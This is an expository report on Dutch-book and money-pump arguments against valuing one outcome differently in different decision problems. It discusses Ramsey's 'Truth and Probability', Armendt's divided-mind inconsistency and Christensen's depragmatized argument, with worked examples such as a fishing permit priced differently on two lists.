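# Dutch-book and money-pump arguments against valuing one outcome differently in different decision problems

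## What it means to value one outcome differently in two decision problems

Dutch-book and money-pump arguments, used in decision theory and the philosophy of belief, start with an agent whose beliefs or preferences don't fit together. They then describe a series of bets or trades that the agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Some philosophers and economists conclude that the agent was irrational from the start. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, introduced the Dutch-book argument in "Truth and Probability" (1926). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that he mentioned it only in passing, which has led to lasting debate about what he intended to show. Donald Davidson and two colleagues published an early money-pump argument in 1955.

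An agent can be inconsistent by assigning one value to an outcome in one decision problem and a different value to the same outcome in another. Philosophers dispute whether this makes the agent irrational, only easy to exploit, or neither. Following the dispute requires a few terms, some of which rest on assumptions that are easy to miss.

### Outcomes, credences and utilities

An *outcome* is a way things may turn out, described in all the respects the agent cares about. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines a "final outcome" in nearly the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) has an example that shows how much detail this requires. Someone is choosing between cocoa and lemonade for the weekend, and likes lemonade better on hot days than on cold ones. "I drink lemonade" is not yet an outcome, because its desirability depends on the weather.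 "I drink lemonade in hot weather" comes closer, but if the person also cares who shares the drink, the description must include that too.

A *decision problem* is a set of options, the outcomes they may lead to, and how these are presented to the agent, including their wording, their order, and which ones appear side by side. Textbook definitions usually omit presentation, on the assumption that it makes no difference to a rational agent. The definition here includes it because that assumption is the one in dispute.

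A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Pettigrew (2020), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the examples of being 70% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 0.001% sure that one's lottery ticket will win. A *utility* is a number that measures how desirable an outcome is to the agent. The *expected utility* of an option combines the two. One multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results:

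EU = p₁·u(o₁) + p₂·u(o₂) + …

Suppose a fishing permit is worth 90 dollars to an agent if the season opens and 10 dollars if it does not, because the permit can then be refunded for that amount. For sums this small, dollars can stand in for utilities. If the agent has a credence of 0.75 that the season will open, the permit's expected utility is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70 dollars. According to the orthodox theory, a rational agent prefers the option with the greatest expected utility.

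### Why different numbers need not be different values

Utilities have no natural zero or unit because of how decision theorists derive them. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory credits the method to Ramsey and, later, to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is then 3/4 if we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if we set them at 1 and 5.

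Both sets of numbers represent her preferences equally well. The second comes from the first by the rule u′ = 4u + 1. In general, any u′ = a·u + b with a positive a represents the same preferences as u, because it changes the expected utility of every option from EU to a·EU + b, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Likewise, Celsius and Fahrenheit give different numbers for today's temperature, but we can use either scale to tell which of two days is warmer and whether the rise from Monday to Tuesday was twice the rise from Tuesday to Wednesday, and we will get the same answers.

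An outcome can have a utility of 10 in one decision problem and 1 in another without any change in what the agent wants. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 0, 10 and 20 in the first problem and 0, 1 and 2 in the second. In both, the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome for sure and a fair coin toss between the other two, so these are the same preferences on two scales. Changing the scale preserves the ratios between differences in utility. In an example from Arbital's *Utility function*, no ice cream, vanilla and chocolate have utilities of 0, 5 and 8, which means that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% of the size of the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

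An agent might assign three outcomes the values 0, 10 and 20 in one decision problem and 0, 15 and 20 in another. To give up the middle outcome for a gamble between the best and the worst, it needs an even chance of the best in the first problem and a three-in-four chance in the second. No choice of zero and unit turns one set of values into the other. If the second set were 0, 25 and 20, the order would change too, and the agent would prefer the middle outcome to the one it ranked best in the first problem. Real differences in value show up in the rate at which the agent trades one outcome for another and in which of two outcomes it prefers. The question whether an agent values an outcome more in one problem than in another has no answer until something fixes the scale, so *context-dependent valuation* means assigning one outcome different values in different decision problems *on a common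 scale*.

### The permit

The usual way to hold the scale fixed is to measure value in money. Suppose now that the agent knows for certain that the permit gives its holder one season's fishing in one bay. In context A, the permit is on a price list with more expensive permits. In context B, it is on a list with cheaper ones. The agent cares about fishing and money but not about lists. Even so, its *fair price* for the permit, the price at which it is indifferent between buying and selling, is 70 dollars in context A and 50 dollars in context B.

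A trader who knows this offers the agent the permit for 69 dollars in context A. The agent accepts because it values the permit at 70 dollars there. The trader then offers to buy the permit back for 51 dollars in context B, and the agent accepts because it values the permit at only 50 dollars there. If the agent began with 100 dollars and no permit, it has 31 dollars and the permit after the first trade, and 82 dollars and no permit after the second. It has lost 18 dollars overall, even though it judged each trade to be a one-dollar gain at the time.

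In general, if the fair prices are v(A) and v(B), with v(A) the higher, and the trader leaves the agent a margin of e on each trade, a round trip costs the agent v(A) − v(B) − 2e. Here that is 70 − 50 − 2 = 18, so five round trips cost 90. An agent with the same fair price in both contexts cannot lose in this way, because it never buys the permit for more than that price or sells it for less.

The example is also consistent with the agent valuing the permit the same in both contexts but valuing money 1.4 times as much in context B. The trader profits under either description, because the profit comes from the change in the rate at which the agent will exchange permits for dollars. The agent's preferences also reverse under either description. Offered a choice between the permit and 60 dollars, it takes the permit in A and the 60 dollars in B.

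Unequal valuations do not guarantee a loss, however. If the agent had first bought the permit for 49 dollars in context B and then sold it for 71 in context A, it would have gained 22 dollars with the same valuations. And an agent that valued the permit at 70 whenever it held one, and at 50 whenever it did not, would turn down both of the trader's offers. The agent loses money only if it buys when its valuation is high and sells when its valuation is low, whether by someone's arrangement or by chance.

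### Dutch books and money pumps

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose whatever happens. Hájek's *Dutch Book Arguments* states at the outset the assumption that links beliefs to bets. Under this assumption, an agent with a credence of 1/2 in heads values a bet that pays a dollar on heads at 50 cents, and is indifferent between buying and selling it at that price. In Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Alan has a credence of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and a credence of 0.5 that not all of them are. He will therefore pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if the first claim is true, and 50p for a bet that returns £1 if the second is. Exactly one of the bets must win, so Alan pays £1.10 for both, gets back £1, and is certain to lose 10p.

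The example is an instance of a theorem that whenever an agent's betting prices violate the laws of probability, some set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that if the prices obey those laws, no finite set of bets at those prices is a Dutch book. Hájek insists that the argument needs both theorems. He observes that people who violate a rule will eventually die, but that this is no reason to follow the rule, since those who follow it die as well. Similarly, a sure loss can count against an agent only if an agent whose prices obey the laws of probability could have avoided it.

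A *money pump* is a sequence of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it having paid for something it could have kept for free. The standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, it pays a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The permit agent can be money-pumped with only one good and two contexts. Not every loss is a sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance what decision problem it faces, that the exploiter not rely on knowledge the agent lacks, and that the agent's preferences stay constant during the trades.

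Whether the permit agent meets the last condition depends on what one counts as its preferences. Its price for the permit changes between the first trade and the second, but the rule that ties the price to the context stays the same. The condition about knowledge also matters, because an agent that foresaw the offer of 51 might well decline to pay 69. Money-pump theorists have written a good deal about agents with foresight, but the permit example shows only what happens to an agent that responds to each offer without anticipating the next.

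Dutch books test an agent's credences, while money pumps test its preferences. The bets in a Dutch book can usually all be placed at once, whereas the trades in a money pump follow one another. But Talbott (2001) describes three wagers that together cost an agent two cents in every possible case, although the third cannot be made at the same time as the other two. This is a *diachronic* Dutch book, while Alan's is *synchronic*. Rabinowicz, in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*, treats money pumps and both kinds of Dutch book as one family of "pragmatic arguments", in which the agent acts to its own guaranteed disadvantage at the hands of a bookie who knows no more about the world than it does. Throughout this report, *exploitable* means open to a sure loss of this kind.

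Context-dependent valuation can appear in either a money pump or a Dutch book. The permit story is closest to a money pump. For a Dutch book, suppose an agent prices a one-dollar bet on rain at 70 cents under one wording and at 50 cents under another. A bettor sells the agent the bet for 69 cents under the first wording and buys it back for 51 cents under the second. Whether or not it rains, the payouts cancel and the agent loses 18 cents. One agent's inconsistent prices create the kind of opportunity that Hájek compares to arbitrage, the riskless profit a dealer makes when one good has different prices in two markets.

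Unlike the agents in the standard examples, the permit agent in both versions may be consistent within context A and within context B, with credences that obey the probability laws and preferences that fit a utility function in each. Alan's two credences clash at a single moment, whereas any inconsistency in the permit agent is between the contexts. Anyone arguing against the agent therefore has to explain why its valuations in A and B should be consistent with each other.

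### Noise, news and changed tastes

A price of 70 on one occasion and 50 on another does not establish context-dependent valuation, because at least three other things can produce the same two prices.

The agent may simply be erratic. Its price for the permit might, for example, wander between 45 and 75 without any pattern in either context. A trader can profit from this too, by offering to sell at 69 and buy at 51, then waiting for the agent's price to rise above 69 and later fall below 51. With context-dependent valuation he doesn't have to wait, because he can change the agent's price himself by choosing which list to show. Asking the agent for its price many times in each context can distinguish the two cases. Random errors average out to about the same price in both contexts, whereas a context effect leaves a difference between the averages that persists however many times the agent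 is asked.

Or the agent may have learned something. The permit is worth 90 in an open season and 10 in a closed one, so if a report on fish stocks lowers the agent's credence in an open season from 0.75 to 0.5, the permit's expected value falls from 70 to 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 10 = 50. The agent still values each outcome as it did before, but now thinks an open season is less likely. If it bought the permit at 69 before the report and sold it at 51 afterwards, it has again lost 18 dollars, but it is hard to see any fault in that. The trader on the other side either had read the report beforehand, and so knew more than the agent, or was taking a risk, since the report might have raised the permit's expected value.

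Finally, the agent's tastes may have changed for good. In this case, it has lost interest in fishing and now values the permit at 50 dollars on any list. Someone who sold it the permit last month and buys it back today makes 18 dollars, but cannot repeat the trade. Showing the agent the first list again would restore the price of 70 only if the valuation depended on context. Asking for the agent's price in A, then B, then A again, with no news in between, is therefore a better test than a single comparison. Prices of 70, 50 and 70 point to the context, while prices of 70, 50 and 50 point to news or a new taste. With real agents, the causes will often be mixed, and one round of questions may not separate them.

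### Four answers

Suppose the tests give clear results and the agent really does value the permit at 70 in one context and at 50 in the other. Ramsey, on one reading, and later David Christensen hold that the inconsistency itself is the fault and that the sure loss only reveals it. On this view, the agent would be equally at fault if there were no one to trade with. Gustafsson and other defenders of money pumps give exploitability a larger role. They hold that if an agent's preferences would lead it, in some possible situation and with full knowledge of the set-up, to pay for what it could have kept for free, this proves that the preferences are irrational.

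Critics answer that being exploitable is only a risk of loss. Hájek, setting out objections of this kind, notes that most people rightly believe there are no bookies nearby who would exploit them, and that an agent who does meet one can turn down the bets. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) rejects the Dutch-book argument and extends the same objections to money pumps. Another answer is that the values may legitimately differ, because the context can change which features of a thing matter in a comparison, as when speed decides between one pair of cars and safety between another. John Broome would reply that the context belongs in the description of an option if it makes a difference to the option, and otherwise should not change the option's value.

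## Ramsey's argument that choice must not depend on how options are presented

Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" when he was twenty-three, and it was published in 1931, the year after his death. The pages around his brief remark about a Dutch book are mostly about how to use what a person would choose to measure the strength of her desires and beliefs. His objection to choices that depend on how options are presented is based on this method.

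### Measuring value and belief from choices

The traditional way to measure a belief is to offer someone a bet and see what odds she will accept. Ramsey thought this method was sound in principle but inexact, because an extra pound means less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people like or dislike betting for its own sake. He wanted bets whose prizes were whatever the person ultimately values, which requires a scale of value. The lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam produced such a scale, but it used known chances, and Ramsey could not assume that the person had numerical credences when he was trying to measure them.

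His solution starts from a proposition that the person does not care about. He calls a proposition *ethically neutral* if two possible worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always equally good to her. Suppose a coin lies under a cup, and she does not care which way up it is. She prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between two gambles. The first gives her Cardiff if the coin shows heads and Amsterdam if it shows tails, and the second gives her the reverse. If she thought heads more likely, she would take the first gamble, and if she thought tails more likely, she would take the second. So if she is indifferent between the gambles, her credence in heads is 1/2.

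This one credence is enough to compare differences in value. Take four outcomes, α, β, γ and δ, and suppose she is indifferent between "α if heads, δ if tails" and "β if heads, γ if tails". Then

½α + ½δ = ½β + ½γ, and so α − β = γ − δ.

The step from β up to α is as large as the step from δ up to γ. We can find the point halfway between any two outcomes in the same way. If Dublin for certain is as good to her as Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails, Dublin lies halfway up the scale. If Bangkok for certain is as good to her as Cardiff on heads and Dublin on tails, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up, which is the position we got from the lottery.

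With values in hand, Ramsey can define every other credence by a bet. If she is indifferent between α for certain and a gamble that gives β if p is true and γ if it is false, then

credence in p = (α − γ) / (β − γ).

Suppose she is indifferent between going to Bangkok for certain and a gamble that sends her to Cardiff if it is raining in Oslo and to Amsterdam if it is not. If Amsterdam has value 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1, then her credence that it is raining in Oslo is 3/4. Ramsey adds that we have to assume we would get the same number whichever outcomes we used in the gamble.

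Ramsey's construction rests on eight axioms. There must be an ethically neutral proposition with a credence of 1/2, and the comparisons must come out the same whichever such proposition we use. Indifference between options and equality between differences in value must both be transitive. For any three outcomes, there must be a fourth whose difference in value from the third equals the difference between the first two, and for any two outcomes, there must be one halfway between them in value. Continuity rules out gaps in the scale, and the axiom of Archimedes rules out differences too large for any number of smaller steps to cover. Ramsey only sketched the proof that these axioms yield a numerical scale. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls the theorem "somewhat incomplete" and offers a new one that doesn't need ethically neutral propositions.

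### The passage about the form of the offer

Ramsey derives the laws of probability from his definitions, then asks what is wrong with someone who breaks them. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, points out the order of Ramsey's answer. Ramsey first calls credences that break the laws of probability inconsistent, in the sense that they violate the laws of preference between options. These laws include transitivity and the rule that if α is better than β, then β for certain cannot be better than a gamble that gives α if p is true and β if it is not. He then claims that the choices of anyone who violated these laws would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered him", which he calls absurd. He adds only afterwards that a cunning bettor could make a book against this person, who would then lose in any event.

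The cyclic preferences of the standard money pump (A over B, B over C, C over A) illustrate his point. If someone with these preferences chooses between A and B, and then between her pick and C, she ends up with C. If she first chooses between B and C and is then offered A, she ends up with A, and if she first chooses between C and A and is then offered B, she ends up with B. The same three options are available each time, so whoever sets the order decides which one she gets.

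The claim is harder to defend for some of Ramsey's other laws. Hájek finds the charge of inconsistency plausible for transitivity but much less so for continuity and the axiom of Archimedes, which theorists adopt largely so that utilities will be real numbers. Someone who would not trade a friend's life for any number of ice creams breaks the axiom of Archimedes, but she may still make the same choice whatever the wording of the offer. And it is not irrational to have no outcome exactly halfway between two others, since a person may simply have few outcomes to rank. Ramsey's remark about the form of the offer therefore applies at most to the laws about how preferences fit together, not to those that guarantee there are enough of them.

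### Rain and no rain

Suppose an agent's fair price is 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.6 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. Payments are in units of value, so a payment of 1 is always worth 1 to the agent. The agent values the two bets at 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 when it prices them separately, but at 1 when it prices them together, because holding both guarantees a payment of 1. A trader who buys both bets from the agent at the separate prices pays 0.9, collects 1 whatever the weather, and gains 0.1. The agent loses by selling bets because its prices add up to less than 1, whereas Alan lost by buying them because his credences about whales added up to 1.1.

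By Ramsey's definition, the agent has no settled credence in rain. The bet on rain gives a credence of 0.3. The bet on no rain also measures the agent's credence in rain, since it gives 0 if it rains and 1 if it does not, and the agent is indifferent between it and 0.6 for certain. Putting α = 0.6, β = 0 and γ = 1 into the definition gives (0.6 − 1) / (0 − 1) = 0.4. So the agent breaks the proviso that every gamble must give the same ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, Ramsey's definition of credence presupposes that a person's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. His derivation therefore shows only that anyone whose choices the method can measure obeys this law. Showing that choices should be measurable in this way takes a further argument.

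On one interpretation of the passage, the agent is at fault *because* the bettor can make it lose for certain. Many presentations of the Dutch-book argument take this form, but the rain example shows a flaw in it. The trader could have sold both bets to the agent at the same prices. The agent would then have paid 0.9, collected 1, and gained 0.1 whatever the weather. Hájek calls this a "Czech Book". Swapping buyer and seller turns any Dutch book at an agent's fair prices into a sure gain, whereas an agent whose fair prices obey the laws of probability faces neither a sure loss nor a sure gain at those prices. Access to a sure gain therefore seems as good a reason to break the laws as exposure to a sure loss is to obey them.

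Hájek repairs the argument by considering every bet the agent should accept, including bets at better than its fair price. Suppose a consistent agent's fair prices are 0.3 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains and 0.7 for a bet that pays 1 if it doesn't. If someone offers it the first bet for 0.25 and the second for 0.65, it will buy both, pay 0.9 and collect 1. Consistent agents can therefore make sure gains too, so the possibility of a sure gain is no longer a reason to break the laws of probability. But only inconsistent agents will accept a finite set of bets that is certain to lose. Each bet that a consistent agent accepts has an expected value of at least zero by its own credences, so any finite set of them does too, and a set that was certain to lose would have an expected value below zero.

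Hájek holds that this repaired argument was already implicit in Ramsey. Ramsey's wording gives this reading some support, because he writes of the odds "acceptable" to a person, and a person finds both fair and favourable odds acceptable. The repair restores the asymmetry between loss and gain, but it does not establish that an agent who merely could lose for certain is irrational.

### The sure loss as an illustration

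Brian Skyrms, an American philosopher, and after him Armendt think that Ramsey meant the sure loss only to illustrate an inconsistency the agent already has before any trader turns up. Skyrms, whom Hájek quotes, takes the laws of probability to be conditions for "the consistent evaluation of betting arrangements no matter how described". Armendt calls the fault *divided-mind inconsistency*, which means giving one thing two different evaluations at the same time, when both guide choice. On his account, every Dutch book against credences that break the laws of probability is a more elaborate version of the trader's method with the fishing permit.

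The order of Ramsey's sentences favours this interpretation, since he calls the person's choices absurd before he mentions the bettor. He also describes the laws of probability as "laws of consistency" that extend formal logic to partial beliefs. But he later explains this consistency as the kind that "shall prevent a book being made against you", which suggests that the book is more than an illustration. Armendt claims only that his reading is very plausible.

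This change improves the argument, whatever Ramsey intended. Many standard objections, such as that the agent can refuse to bet, apply only to the betting story and, as Armendt argues, do not remove the inconsistency. He compares the agent to a person who believes both a claim and its denial, whose beliefs conflict even if nobody ever asks her to act on them. For Armendt, a divided mind is a flaw in a set of judgments, and a person who has it need not be foolish or blameworthy. The flaw may be small in a complicated situation, and a large enough reward for inconsistency could make it worth having.

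Armendt does not derive the claim that a divided mind is a flaw from a deeper principle, because he thinks it hard to find one more secure than the claim itself. In particular, he does not derive it from the advice to pursue one's goals effectively, so his argument avoids the objection that inconsistency is sometimes profitable. But without a deeper principle, he offers little to persuade someone who sees nothing wrong with a divided mind.

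### Whether the agent really values one thing twice

The accusation depends on the claim that the agent has given a single thing two values. In the rain example, we can check this claim without adding any prices together, by comparing what the agent gains or loses from three transactions in each kind of weather.

| Transaction | If it rains | If it does not rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the bet on no rain for 0.6 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
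| Buy the bet on rain for 0.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| Buy the bet on rain for 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

The first two transactions have identical results. Yet the agent will sell the bet on no rain for 0.6, which it considers a fair price, and will not buy the bet on rain for 0.4, because it thinks that bet is worth only 0.3. It accepts or rejects the same gamble depending on how the gamble is described, which is a pure case of the absurdity Ramsey identified. The trader profits because he buys the bet on rain from the agent for 0.3 and, by buying the bet on no rain, in effect sells the bet on rain back to it for 0.4.

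However, the argument relies on the agent being willing to buy and sell each bet at the same price. Suppose the agent would buy the bets on rain and no rain for 0.3 and 0.6, but would sell them only for 0.4 and 0.7. Selling the bet on no rain for 0.7 has the same results as buying the bet on rain for 0.3, and the agent accepts both, so the conflict disappears. A trader who buys both bets from this agent pays 1.1 and gets back 1. Hájek reports that the statistician Cedric Smith showed in 1961 that agents with separate buying and selling prices can avoid sure losses while violating probability theory. Armendt defines a fair price as the least favourable one the agent will accept, because assuming that the agent would both buy and sell at that price would take for granted part of what the argument has to prove.

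There is also a gap in the argument for propositions that do not cover every possibility. The law in question is that if p and q cannot both be true, the credence in "p or q" is the sum of the credences in each. A bet on a die showing 5 and a bet on its showing 6 together pay exactly what one bet on "5 or 6" pays. Writing V for the agent's value, Armendt sets out what the argument needs:

V(bet on 5) + V(bet on 6) = V(both bets together) = V(bet on "5 or 6").

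The second equality follows from consistency, because the two bets together are the same gamble as the single bet. The first equality requires a further assumption, which philosophers call the package principle, that a package is worth the sum of its parts. Consistency does not guarantee this, because an agent could value the package and the single bet equally, but value neither at the sum of the separate prices.

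Armendt gives an example in which it fails. He has 2 dollars, the bus costs 1 and a cab costs 6. He would risk a dollar to win 6 dollars if a die lands on 6, and he would take the same bet on a 5. He will not take both bets, because if he loses both he has to walk home. He answers that dollars do not measure everything at stake here, and that payoffs in units of value would include the walk. A critic can still insist that the two losses together are worse than their sum. But then she should also object to doubling the stake on a single bet, which means rejecting Ramsey's earlier assumption that a person will bet on a proposition at the same odds whatever the stake. Armendt concludes that she is objecting to the whole practice of representing beliefs by betting odds.

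This reply works when the package is worth less than its parts, but not when it is worth more, as when someone pays more for one broad insurance policy than for two narrow ones that together cover the same risks. An agent who will buy the rain bets for 0.3 and 0.6, and the pair for 1, also values the package more than its parts, and could explain that it places extra value on certainty. Armendt admits that nothing in the betting scenario rules this out. He answers that such cases are too uncommon to spoil the scenario as an illustration, which is reasonable but would be a weak defence if the scenario were meant as a proof.

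Utility theory does not settle the matter either. Expected utilities add up in the required way, but theorists choose their axioms partly to obtain that result. Ramsey acknowledged in *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short note from 1929, that consistency requires us to maximise expected value if we use probability to measure utility, but that we should not use that rule if we measure utility in some other way, such as in money. The additivity of value therefore comes from using probability to measure utility.

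Another doubt is about what counts as "the same thing". Skyrms counts two descriptions of a bet as equivalent if logic shows that they pay out in the same circumstances. Hájek replies that two logically equivalent sentences are still two sentences, and that an agent who fails to notice their equivalence may have overlooked something rather than contradicted herself. This is a weak defense of the rain agent, since anyone can see that it will either rain or not, but it is a better one when the equivalence takes a long proof to establish. Philosophers also disagree about which logic should decide equivalence. Brian Weatherson argues that a bet pays only when someone verifies its outcome. If so, a pair of bets on whether it rained on some unrecorded day ten thousand years ago may never pay anything, and an agent who values the pair at less than 1 has made no mistake.

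### From bets to outcomes

In all these examples, the value of each payoff stays fixed. The rain agent values a payment of 1 at 1 in each bet, and is inconsistent only in the prices it sets for chances of receiving that payment. Context-dependent valuation is a different problem because it changes the value of the outcome itself, which the Dutch-book theorem assumes is fixed.

Ramsey's method fails at an earlier step for an agent like this. If its values for three outcomes are 0, 10 and 20 in one decision problem and 0, 15 and 20 in another, the middle outcome lies halfway between the others only in the first, so there is no single scale of value on which to define its credences. The shift in values can also be mistaken for a change of belief. Suppose that in the second problem the agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome if it rains and the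 worst if it does not. On the second scale, its credence in rain is 15/20, or 3/4. An observer who still used the first scale would calculate 10/20, or 1/2, and might conclude that the agent's credence in rain had changed.

The permit agent's credences may obey the laws of probability, so neither those laws nor the Dutch book argument for them directly rules out its inconsistent values for outcomes. Ramsey's more general remark, that choice should not depend on the form of the offer, does apply to the agent. Its choice between the permit and 60 dollars depends on which price list it sees. If the list is only a matter of form, this is the absurdity Ramsey describes, whether or not anyone trades with the agent.

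Armendt's version adds the condition that the two evaluations exist *at the same time*, and one could object that the permit agent has only one price at any moment. Whether this objection succeeds depends largely on what an evaluation is. Armendt treats the beliefs that guide action as lasting dispositions, which a person has even when she is not acting on them. If the agent is permanently disposed to pay 70 on seeing one list and 50 on seeing the other, it has both evaluations all along, and prices of 70, 50 and 70 in a repeated test would be evidence of that. If seeing each list really changes the agent's mind, its current evaluation conflicts with its earlier one. Armendt classes this separately, as change-of-mind inconsistency, and his case against a divided mind does not automatically extend to it.

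Ramsey's axioms also do not settle which features of an offer belong to its form and which to the outcome. His outcomes are whole possible courses of events, so getting the permit after reading the first list is, strictly, a different outcome from getting it after reading the second, and no axiom forbids valuing the two differently. The permit agent cannot defend its choices this way, because it is assumed to care about fishing and money and not about lists.

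## Christensen's argument without the bettor

Armendt locates the rain agent's fault in its evaluations, because it puts two prices on one gamble. David Christensen, an American philosopher, locates the fault in the beliefs that would justify those prices. On his view, the beliefs would be just as faulty if the agent had never priced anything. He argued for this in *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996) and revised the argument after criticism from the philosopher Patrick Maher. His older paper "Clever Bookies and Coherent Beliefs" (1991) compares diachronic Dutch books, in which a trader exploits one person's credences at different times, with sure losses shared between two people. This comparison bears most directly on an agent that values one thing differently in two contexts.

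### Belief and betting

Ramsey and later the statistician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's credences by her preferences, in de Finetti's case by the bets she would accept. On such a definition, any fault in her credences is also a fault in her preferences. Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, objects that credences do more than guide choices. A man who grows more confident that there is a stranger in his house also grows more afraid. An athlete may perform badly because she has little confidence of success, and patients often improve because they are confident that they have taken an effective drug. None of these effects involves weighing options. If a credence were only a disposition to bet, it would be unclear why the people most willing to bet on an intruder are also the most frightened. The natural explanation is that one state, the credence, produces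 both the fear and the willingness to bet.

Christensen also imagines a person who gradually stops caring about things until he has no preferences, though he still has beliefs. If he thought dinner was more likely to be sausages than to be sausages or fish, there would be something wrong with his beliefs, even though no bet could tempt him. Christensen finds it strained to say that the fault lies in the inconsistent preferences this person would form if he began to care about things again.

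The 1996 paper also argues that anyone who defends the laws of probability as rules for belief should not equate credences with preferences. Such rules are of interest only if people can break them, for instance by being confident of sausages without being at least as confident of sausages or fish. Here one credence has failed to produce another that ought to accompany it. If this can happen, a credence can presumably also fail to produce the preference that ought to accompany it, which would be impossible if the two were the same thing.

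Christensen is also unwilling to infer a faulty belief from a practical loss. Even if bookies could force us to bet, the losses would show only that holding the beliefs lost us money. Christensen discusses an example of Maher's in which a superior being offers someone eternal bliss if he comes to believe that pigs can fly. Taking a drug to acquire the belief might be very sensible, but it would give him no evidence that pigs can fly. Christensen therefore thinks we can learn something about beliefs from a Dutch book only if the loss is a symptom of a fault the beliefs have whether or not anyone bets.

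### The four premises

Christensen replaces the definition with a looser link between credences and bets. A credence *sanctions* odds as fair if it justifies the person in being indifferent between the two sides of a bet at those odds. For example, a credence of 2/3 in a claim sanctions as fair a bet that wins 100 dollars if the claim is true and loses 200 if it is false, since 2/3 × 100 equals 1/3 × 200. Someone with this credence might still fail to see the bet as fair, out of confusion or timidity, but her credence would justify her in seeing it that way.

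What a credence justifies also depends on what the person values. If she prefers roast duck to boiled turnips, believing that a coin is fair does not justify her in risking a duck to win a turnip. In 1996, Christensen dealt with such cases by saying that credences sanction the matching odds "other things being equal". In 2001, he dropped this clause and introduced the *simple agent*, who values money, values each extra dollar as much as the last, and values nothing else. The argument then has four premises:

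1. If an agent's credences break the laws of probability, there is a set of bets, at odds matching those credences, that is certain to lose the agent money.
2. A simple agent's credences sanction as fair any monetary bets at odds that match them.
3. For a simple agent, a set of odds offered at the same time is defective if it allows a set of bets whose payoffs are logically guaranteed to leave him with less money.
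4. If a simple agent's credences sanction each of a set of odds as fair, and the set is defective, then his credences are rationally defective.

It follows that a simple agent's credences are rationally defective if they break the laws of probability.

The first premise is the Dutch-book theorem. For example, suppose a simple agent has a credence of 1/3 that it will rain tomorrow and 1/3 that it won't. His credences sanction 100 dollars as a fair price for a bet that pays 300 dollars if it rains, and the same price for a bet that pays 300 dollars if it doesn't. If he sells both bets at that price, he loses 100 dollars whether or not it rains.

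Christensen thinks the second premise would seem plausible even to people who have never heard of expected utility and could not state the laws of probability, and he does not try to prove it. This matters because expected utility theory already assumes that credences obey those laws, so using it to support the premise would be circular.

The third premise relies on the agent's own standards, since he cares only about money and is certain to have less of it. This can be worked out without knowing anything about the weather. Christensen concludes that the problem is internal to the agent's beliefs, as it is when someone believes a contradiction, and does not depend on how well those beliefs fit the world.

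Premise 4 moves the fault from the odds to the credences, and this step is the main reason for introducing the simple agent. A person who already has a roast duck will usually want a second one less. Two bets that each pay a duck could therefore be fair separately but unfair together, without any fault in her beliefs. Christensen calls this *value interference*. Armendt's traveller, who would risk one dollar on a die but not the two he has for the bus, is another example. For a simple agent, winning or losing one bet does not change the value of the money in the next.

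Christensen tests an ordinary person's credences by imagining them in a simple agent, someone with very simple values, and seeing which betting odds they sanction there. He admits that no such agents exist. If the odds are defective, he thinks it plausible that the credences were already defective, because he sees no reason to think the simple values caused the defect. His conclusion therefore extends to people who value many things, people who would refuse to bet, and even someone with no preferences.

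He mentions that replacing dollars with units of value is another way to reach ordinary people. A winner of 2 units would receive goods worth exactly 2 units to her at the time of payment, so a second duck would count for less than the first. The argument would then apply to everyone directly, but Christensen suspects it would persuade fewer people because its premises are harder to grasp intuitively.

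### Whether fair bets stay fair together

Maher's "Depragmatized Dutch Book Arguments" (1997) criticises Christensen's 1996 argument and similar ones by other philosophers. Maher objects that nobody can judge the claim that credences sanction matching odds "other things being equal" without knowing which other things are meant. There is a further difficulty if those things are unequal. If a set of odds is bad only because the agent values each extra dollar less than the last, the badness comes from how she values money, and we have no reason to blame her credences. Christensen accepts this criticism and responds with the simple agent.

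Maher's other objection is that the argument, as he reconstructs it, needs the extra premise that if an agent's beliefs sanction each of two bets as fair, they also sanction the two together. This is a form of the package principle. One could support it with the law that the probabilities of incompatible claims add up, but that is one of the laws the argument is supposed to establish.

Christensen answers that he never used Maher's premise, because his own premises are about sets of odds and do not require the agent to regard any combined bet as fair. But he sees that a similar doubt applies to premise 4. The agent who has credence 1/3 in rain and 1/3 in no rain might admit that the odds are defective as a set but deny that this shows a defect in his beliefs. Christensen replies that the premise draws on a general idea that beliefs should fit together, which appeals to people who have no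 opinion about whether probabilities add up.

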